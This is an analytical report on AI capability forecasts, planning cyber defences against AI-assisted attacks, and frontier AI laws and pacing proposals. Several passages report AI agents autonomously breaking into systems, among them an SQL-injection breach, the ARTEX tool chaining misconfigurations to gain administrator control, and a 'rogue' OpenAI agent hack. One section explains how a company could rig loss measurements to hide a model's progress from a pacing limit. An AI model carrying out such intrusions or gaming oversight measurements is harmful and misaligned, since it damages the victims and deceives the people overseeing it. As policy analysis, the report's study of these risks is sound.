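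Their forecasts of when AI would reach particular levels were much less precise. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, gives December 2026 as the central date for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The 95% interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

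*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions, some of which overestimated the speed of progress. It predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was about 75%. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after about three years.

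The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, their new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. After METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier, forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A reader who saw only one of these revisions could think the scenario was far too fast or nearly right, depending on which one. Both revisions are changes in forecasts, and the scenario's main predictions, which are for 2027, cannot yet be checked.

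The record is too short to say how much to trust any forecaster. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The known misses are also not independent, since the same forecasters in 2021 underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, probably for the same reasons. It would be a mistake to correct for those misses by assuming that progress will always beat expectations. Experts expected AI to save the developers in METR's first trial a lot of time, but it slowed them down.

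## Planning security for capabilities that do not exist yet

People who defend computer networks have to act on forecasts, even unreliable ones, because most defences take time to build. If a defence takes L months to build, it has to withstand the AI that attackers will have when it is finished. Time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) over those months, where D is the doubling time in months.

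Over a 12-month project, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026, it would reach 89 or 272 hours. A defence that takes a year to install and stays in use for three more would face growth of about 116-fold or 10,000-fold over those four years. Because this range is so wide, being able to replace the defence cheaply is more useful than any forecast.

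Task length is only a rough guide to danger. An attacker may need just one success in many attempts, so a 50% horizon can understate the risk. But a defender who notices an attack early may stop it however capable the model is. Some weaknesses are so easy to exploit that even a model with ten times the horizon would add little danger. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions to find a way in, and within 90 minutes the agent had exploited an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets outsiders send commands to a database.

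### How long defences take

The quickest defences are automatic. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI wants software to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems immediately, with staff reviewing the response afterwards.

The NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency, now wants organisations to install software fixes within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But installing fixes quickly doesn't protect users while a fix is public and hasn't yet reached them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used such fixes for the Firefox browser to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

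Fast patching has its own risks. Johnson notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused recent US outages. The number of patches is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in October. Organisations that skip testing to patch faster may break their own systems, but testing every fix for a week leaves them exposed for that week.

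Old equipment that nobody can patch has to be isolated or replaced. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026). Buyers therefore need to plan for future attacks before they purchase such equipment.

Changing cryptography takes years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that Google aims to finish its switch in 2029. Otto also says an executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, give a more detailed timetable, in which agencies must convert their most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for digital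 signatures, and the rest by 2035.

Even these dates may be too late for secrets that must be kept for many years, because adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. A message sent with the old methods in 2030 that must stay secret for ten years has to withstand the attacks of 2040.

AI has also made it less certain which methods to adopt. Shortly before the NSA's advice of 2 December, Anthropic disclosed research that weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards at the centre of the US plan. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in the standards. The NSA left them unchanged. Experts told Geller (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses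 should still move quickly to new algorithms.

An organisation that replaces its quantum-vulnerable cryptography now may have to replace it again later, but waiting leaves the vulnerable algorithms in use. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means knowing where each algorithm is used and being able to replace it without disrupting the business. This may not shorten the first migration, but it should make the next one much shorter.

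AI companies face a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so protection has to be ready before training produces anything worth stealing. If a security project takes longer than a training run, the company has to start it before knowing how capable the model will be.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to others, with software that turns them into hacking agents. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents searched faster and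 more thoroughly than people, learned at once from failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

The most prominent tool was ARTEX, which its developers intended for testing an organisation's own defences. It came out in July, and attackers were using it by August. They reportedly used it in a breach at the European Commission in October. On 5 December the FBI described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and said such campaigns had targeted governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The tools can automate every step from the first scan to data theft, often by chaining several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator control.

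Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of them to AI. The daily rate was at least about eight times that of spring, but reports can arrive in clusters, for instance if one breached supplier serves many companies.

Japan's figures are unusually specific. The FBI, by contrast, named no victims and gave no number of incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). These accounts show that AI-assisted attacks are common, but not how fast they are growing.

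Attack reports also arrive late. In early November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks beginning in September. Both statements could be true, since attacks can rise markedly but by less than discoveries. But a planner who waited for official confirmation would have started about two months after attacks began to increase.

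### More attacks without more capable models

The number of successful attacks depends on how many attackers there are, how many attempts each one makes, and how often an attempt succeeds. If the number of attackers doubles, each makes four times as many attempts, and the success rate rises by a quarter, successful attacks increase tenfold. The first two changes don't require a more capable model, and the third could come from better software around the same model.

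Most of the evidence from 2026 points to wider access to AI and heavier use of it. An analyst at CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, said many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The autumn's attacks are therefore poor evidence that the most advanced models had suddenly become more capable, even though the UK's tests found such a jump in the same months.

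Access is also hard to take away. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count between June and late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers rather than attackers, but removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading.

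### How long open models take to catch up

Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them or cut them off. The time such models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before an ability spreads widely. Besides Epoch AI's average on its general index, estimates come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), *How far behind are open models* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*:

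| Source | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
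| Barry | Hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |

Barry's figure is the most relevant to network defence, but Raschka's shortest figure is a reason not to rely on it. Mozilla found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. If the frontier instead doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, the gap would slowly widen.

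A delay of six and a half months is too short for a project that takes a year. To be ready when open models catch up, defenders would have to start five and a half months before the closed model appears. The delay does reduce how far ahead they have to plan, though. The following table gives the horizon that attackers could use at the end of a 12-month project, as a multiple of today's best public model:

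| Attacker's model | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Open model, 93 days behind | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| Open model, 6.5 months behind | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |

The choice of attacker therefore matters about as much as the choice of trend. A small business worried about ordinary criminals might plan for the bottom row, although those criminals can skip the delay by buying illegally resold access to a closed model. A defence ministry should plan for the top row or beyond it, because a foreign state might steal the weights of an unreleased model.

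### Early access for defenders

A company can use the delay before open models catch up by giving defenders a strong model first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to secure important software. If open models trail by six to seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models follow the older trend, they won't match it until about May 2027. A sudden gain by the leading models can therefore give defenders extra time, provided that open models don't make a similar gain.

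Defenders have clearly used AI to fix more flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, though nobody has measured how much Glasswing contributed. Once open models can find some of these flaws, the share of those that users have already patched would be a better measure of Glasswing's success than the number of fixes. The number of fixes includes flaws that attackers would never have found, and fixing those makes nobody safer. The Firefox test also shows how a published fix can help attackers before users install it.

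Companies can give early warning of a discovery as well as early access to a model. Anthropic showed its work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. This gave specialists time to check the results, but a few weeks or even months of warning is too short to complete a migration that takes years.

Defenders may also get less out of the same model than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely and considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. If an attacker's agent breaks something, the attack has only failed, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the disruption it was meant to prevent. The FBI's advice fits this concern, because it limits automation to basic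 containment that staff can review and reverse.

### Planning for today, for the trend or for a jump

A planner can prepare for the present level of AI, for the level a trend predicts, or for a sudden jump. For a 12-month project, the first two approaches compare as follows:

| Level the project prepares for | If horizons double every 7 months | If they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months out of date at completion | 12 months out of date at completion |
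| Seven-month trend | On time | 6 months out of date at completion |
| 3.6-month trend | 11 months to spare | On time |

Preparing for today's level of capability costs least, but it is right only if progress stops or attackers' models stay at least a year behind the frontier. If planners assume the slower trend and progress is faster, their defence will be inadequate by the time it is half built. If they assume the faster trend and progress is slower, they will have spent too much too soon, but the defence will stay adequate for longer, so some of the extra money is still useful. The extra money would be wasted if progress stalled altogether.

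Neither trend accounts for a sudden jump in capability. A model with four times the predicted horizon would leave planners with seven to 14 months less to prepare, depending on the trend. Building every defence for that possibility would be very expensive, so a planner can hold a reserve and decide in advance what will trigger its use. The reserve might include spare equipment, staff on call and permission to disconnect certain systems without another meeting. Possible triggers are a closed model passing a hard hacking test, or an open model matching that result.

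A trigger has to allow for measurement error. Suppose a planner acts whenever a new model's measured horizon is at least twice the predicted one. One new model is measured each month, with a standard error of half a doubling. If progress stays on trend, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 24%. If a model's true horizon were four times the prediction, the trigger would go off 98% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 1.4 times the prediction would catch smaller jumps but raise the chance of a false alarm within a year to 87%. The first response should therefore be cheap and reversible, such as postponing a risky software launch, and expensive measures should wait for a second result.

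Reserves can also fail when everyone needs them at once. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes firms that can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although others in the industry dispute the shortage. A plan to hire help after a jump is worth little if thousands of other organisations have the same plan. A contract that guarantees help costs money even in years when it isn't needed, but it is much more dependable.

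Planners also have to choose between official timescales. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform cyber operations within months. In its annual review in November, the NCSC said AI malware was likely to hit UK infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reports in *NCSC annual review* (2026). A 12-month project that starts in December 2026 would finish just before 2028 only if nothing delayed it.

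Basic security is worthwhile on any of these timescales. Closing an unused internet connection removes a route into the system, whether the attacker is a person, an old open model or next year's best model. Replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones limits how long a stolen credential is useful, whoever steals it. Even advanced models have relied on such weaknesses. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

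The NCSC's finding that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks covers only attacks that defenders noticed, mostly by attackers with cheap tools. OpenAI's newest models still took over Zero Energy, the UK's well-protected but unmonitored test network, and open models may be able to do the same within a year. But current hacking agents are noisy, so an organisation that monitors its systems and can isolate them quickly has a chance to stop an attack that gets past its other defences.

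## Laws, company policies and proposals to limit the pace

Lawmakers mostly decide when rules on frontier AI apply by how much computing power went into training a model, while companies mostly decide by what the model can do. Both also set deadlines in days or months, and models keep improving in the meantime.

### Fixed amounts of computing power

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, which comes from a since-revoked US executive order of October 2023, when no known model had reached it. A company can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, without anyone having to agree on how capable the model is.

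The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that more capable models fall below it each year, because developers get more capability from each operation. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a result that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. After about 15 months it takes 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

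According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic later confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

Under California's SB 53, Anthropic would remain a "frontier developer" if even one of its models had crossed the threshold, so it would still have to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model covers only models above the threshold, so a company could release a model that leads the field without having to publish one. The EU partly addresses this gap by letting the European Commission designate models below its threshold. In California, a state department must recommend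 each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, but any change would require legislation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the US and abroad.

A count of operations also doesn't reflect sudden gains from better methods. If a new training technique doubled a model's abilities, the count would stay the same.

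### Capability thresholds in company policies

Companies try to avoid this problem by naming the dangerous ability itself, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers test for such abilities. The quickest method is to compare a new model with one the company already considers safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, it needs no further tests. Otherwise, testers look for bottlenecks, such as novices' lack of laboratory skills, and check whether the model removes them. The slowest method is to simulate much of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it.

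The quick comparison can't clear a model stronger than all its predecessors, so the most advanced models need the slower tests. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

Because these tests take time, companies need a safety margin between the level that sets off a warning and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It set a sixfold margin so that training could continue while the tests ran. After a fourfold increase, a further 1.5-fold increase would use up the margin. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, sixfold from algorithms and fourfold from extra computing power, that further increase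 takes about six and a half weeks. If growth is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, it takes a little over three weeks.

The same reasoning applies to a margin in time horizons. If horizons double every D months and the dangerous level is M times the warning level, the longest safe gap is D · log₂ M:

| Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 3.6 months, plus a fourfold jump |
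|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months | none |
| 4-fold | 14 months | 7.2 months | none |
| 8-fold | 21 months | 10.8 months | 3.6 months |

The margin has to cover the wait for the next test, the test itself and the installation of safeguards. If a company tests every six months, and testing and installing safeguards take a month each, a fourfold margin would be enough under the old trend but not under the new one. Testing at fixed steps in effective compute makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, provided that the company estimates its algorithmic gains correctly.

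### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which its newest model does not seem close to doing. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate.

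The policy compares the pace with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Statements about the second route changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
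| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Anthropic has met it, based on expected models and overall progress |

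Cotra relied on METR's estimate of a roughly 1.9-fold acceleration, sustained mainly by AI. This reading was reasonable, but the evidence also allowed others, because the estimate was uncertain and the fastest extended period of earlier progress is a stricter baseline than the average. METR thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed in July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

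The word "expect" makes a large practical difference because progress measured over a full year lags behind a sudden change. If progress became twice as fast and stayed there, progress over the past year would be only 1.5 times the old rate after six months. A company that waited for the observed figure to double would act a year late. Anthropic has acknowledged in its filings that it identified a significant past acceleration only after it had happened.

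A trigger based on expectations can work sooner but is harder for outsiders to check. In its filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecasts of future models' scores were among the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment.

Meeting the threshold leads to closer oversight. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the intended aims, and risk reports that outsiders review. These steps do not themselves slow research. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

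### Reporting deadlines and start dates

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give large developers 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

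Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Congress is considering. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

At METR's old and new rates, these delays correspond to the following growth in time horizons:

| Delay | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth at the faster rate |
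|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 15 days (California) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 10% |
| 12 months (between Illinois audits) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 18 months (SAFE AI Act) | 2.6 | 5 | 32-fold |

The difference between New York's deadline and California's matters for containing an incident, but little for tracking capabilities. The 18-month delay before the SAFE AI Act takes effect matters much more. If Congress had passed the act in November 2026, when the best public horizon was 27 hours, horizons would reach about 160 hours (one month of full-time work) by the start date at the old rate and 860 hours (five months) at the new one.

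A short deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the event. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by an OpenAI agent. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader earlier bill, SB 1047.

Official summaries of the evidence are also coming out more often. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, began as an annual publication. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced its o3 results about two weeks after that cut-off, so Bengio added a note about them. Because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, the team issued two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and one on safeguards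 in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026. At METR's latest doubling rate, the nine months between the first edition and the first update would contain 2.5 doublings, and the ten weeks between the second update and the second edition about 0.6.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on loss

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a safety milestone specific to it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes an example milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

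Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know which ones. The timing depends on how one interprets the recent drop in loss. OpenAI's main models of 2024 and 2025 had losses of about 0.90. If loss fell from there at the rate that Cotra and Denain fitted from February 2026, it would reach 0.70 around June 2027 and 0.68 less than seven weeks later. If it slowed from now on to its average rate since 2022, it would not reach 0.70 until about mid-2028. Developers would therefore have about six months in the first case, or about a year and a half in the second, to agree on the limit, the milestone and how to check both.

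The first obstacle is that companies use different tokenizers, which makes their models hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Companies would therefore have to agree on a shared set of text and measure loss per character.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that loss can't show what an agent will do when given access to other systems. It proposes instead to test models in isolated environments, to see how they complete tasks and whether they respect limits on their access. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they become inadequate as models improve, and a first round can miss abilities that a better setup would reveal.

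Kaplan supports shared measures but wants a complete system that makes up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure. A limit on loss alone would have allowed OpenAI to go from GPT-4o to o3, one of the largest gains of recent years, because the two models had almost the same loss. Anthropic has proposed three other public measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's.

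These measures would cover different ways of getting around a limit. If a company improved its models through reinforcement learning, their loss would not change, but the company might spend a larger share of its computing power on research. But companies using several measures also need to agree in advance what happens when the results conflict, as loss and benchmark scores did in 2026.

### Cheating and stored-up progress

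The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, supports a limit on loss but prefers other forms of pacing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show that a company could cheat by making a model give the letter Z zero probability. The model would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable.

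Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one could have a large effect. Suppose a company trained its model to give a probability of one in a million to a formatting token that makes up 1% of the test text. If the model had previously predicted that token about as well as others, its measured loss would rise by about 0.13, enough to hide ten months of progress at the recent rate. The company could later undo the change with a little extra training. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and do some training of their own to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, auditors and companies could disagree about whether an unusual training method is cheating or legitimate.

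Under the limit, companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them in larger pretraining runs, which would build up an "overhang" of unused progress. If algorithms improved sixfold and computing power fourfold during a one-year limit, a company could train with 24 times the effective compute as soon as the limit ended. A company that broke the agreement could increase its effective compute by the same amount, and a thief could pass the algorithms to a rival.

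Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress that follows outweighs the time gained, and companies might lift the limit gradually or never. They also think that current pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than pretraining. They also want limits on algorithmic progress, and a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki did not specify.

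### Moving computing power away from research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow progress by moving computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Each company would log what its chips do and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

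A large cut in research computing power may slow progress by less than it seems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the speed of progress at a given level of AI capability as proportional to the square root of the computing power used for research. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would then reduce the speed to

√(0.20 / 0.66) ≈ 0.55

of its earlier value. Gan also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed every year if the share stays the same. After about ten months, research at the 20% share would be as fast as it had been before the cut, even without allowing for help from more capable AI. A lasting slowdown would require the share to keep falling or total computing power to stop growing.

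This policy responds to progress from reinforcement learning better than a loss limit does, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power. The policy protects less against a sudden jump from a discovery that needs few experiments.

### How long a pause could last

Under the AI Futures Project's more ambitious Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan models whether both countries would have reason to keep such an agreement.

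In Gan's example, the country in second place starts six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader:

speed of follower = own research + δ · (leader's level − follower's level)

δ sets how quickly knowledge spreads. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

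During a pause both countries stop advancing, but they continue to add chips. If the follower secretly restarted, its research would be faster the longer the pause had lasted. After 24 months of pause it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. The leader would have to discover the breach and respond within a shrinking period, so it would need more intensive and expensive monitoring. Once the period falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore lasts for a limited time:

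| Assumption | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Verified safety research by both countries | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Not at all |

None of these periods is close to Plan A's five years. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact dates mean little, since Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and assumed how much each country values the outcomes. The mechanism is more general. In the model, the response time shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would prevent this. It would also hurt everyone who wanted more computing power for other purposes.

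Monitoring would be harder if dangerous models needed less computing power. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. After a sixfold improvement in algorithms, about 5,400 chips would be enough. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine Plan A, because the plan lets countries publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them.

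### The case against limits

Some critics may accept that progress is fast and still consider a limit premature. The drop in OpenAI's loss could be a temporary catch-up, and some of METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores show hardly any acceleration. Larsen and colleagues think AI should slow down now in any case, so the lack of a clear link between loss and particular dangers does not concern them. Those who disagree have good reason to be concerned, because without such a link nobody can explain why developers should stop at a loss of 0.70 and not at 0.60.

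Limits also delay the benefits of stronger models. Delaying Mythos Preview by a year, for example, would have postponed its use in fixing vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, but also attacks with models of similar ability.

A country that slows down alone may increase the danger. Gan tested two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before companies could use new models for research. With a foreign rival still racing, both rules lowered the chance of a catastrophe from the leading country's AI but raised the chance worldwide. They slowed the leader mostly near the end, when the rival could catch up at a high level of capability.

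*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under the common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

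These results weigh against acting alone, but not against common limits. The large benefits of a common rule, however, depend on the model's starting assumption that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also reports results for 25%, and neither figure is an estimate from data. People who think the risk is far lower would put more weight on the downsides of delay.

### Acting on weak evidence

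The first International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may impose burdens that do not help or are not needed, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that a serious harm will occur without a rule, L the size of the harm, e the share of it that the rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule. Acting is worthwhile on average if

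p · e · L > C

If a harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of a rule to prevent it, a rule that worked perfectly would be worthwhile when the chance of the harm without it is above 5%. If companies could evade half of the rule, that chance would have to be above 10%. People who agree on the evidence about AI progress can therefore disagree about limits, because they differ on how serious the harm would be or how well the rule would work. A less burdensome rule, such as a duty to report test results, can be justified by much weaker evidence than a limit on training.

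Waiting for evidence is less attractive because it arrives slowly. In the earlier example with one new model a month, it took about eight months to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of seven. If legislators waited that long and then immediately passed a law with an 18-month lead time, it would take effect about 26 months after the change of pace. At the faster pace, time horizons would have doubled more than seven times by then, growing about 150-fold.

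Legislators could shorten the wait by passing the law in advance, setting up the regulator immediately and having the limits take effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. The limits could then start after eight months, or 4.7-fold growth. The threshold might be out of date by the time it was needed, as the 10²⁶ threshold already is for some models that have advanced the frontier.
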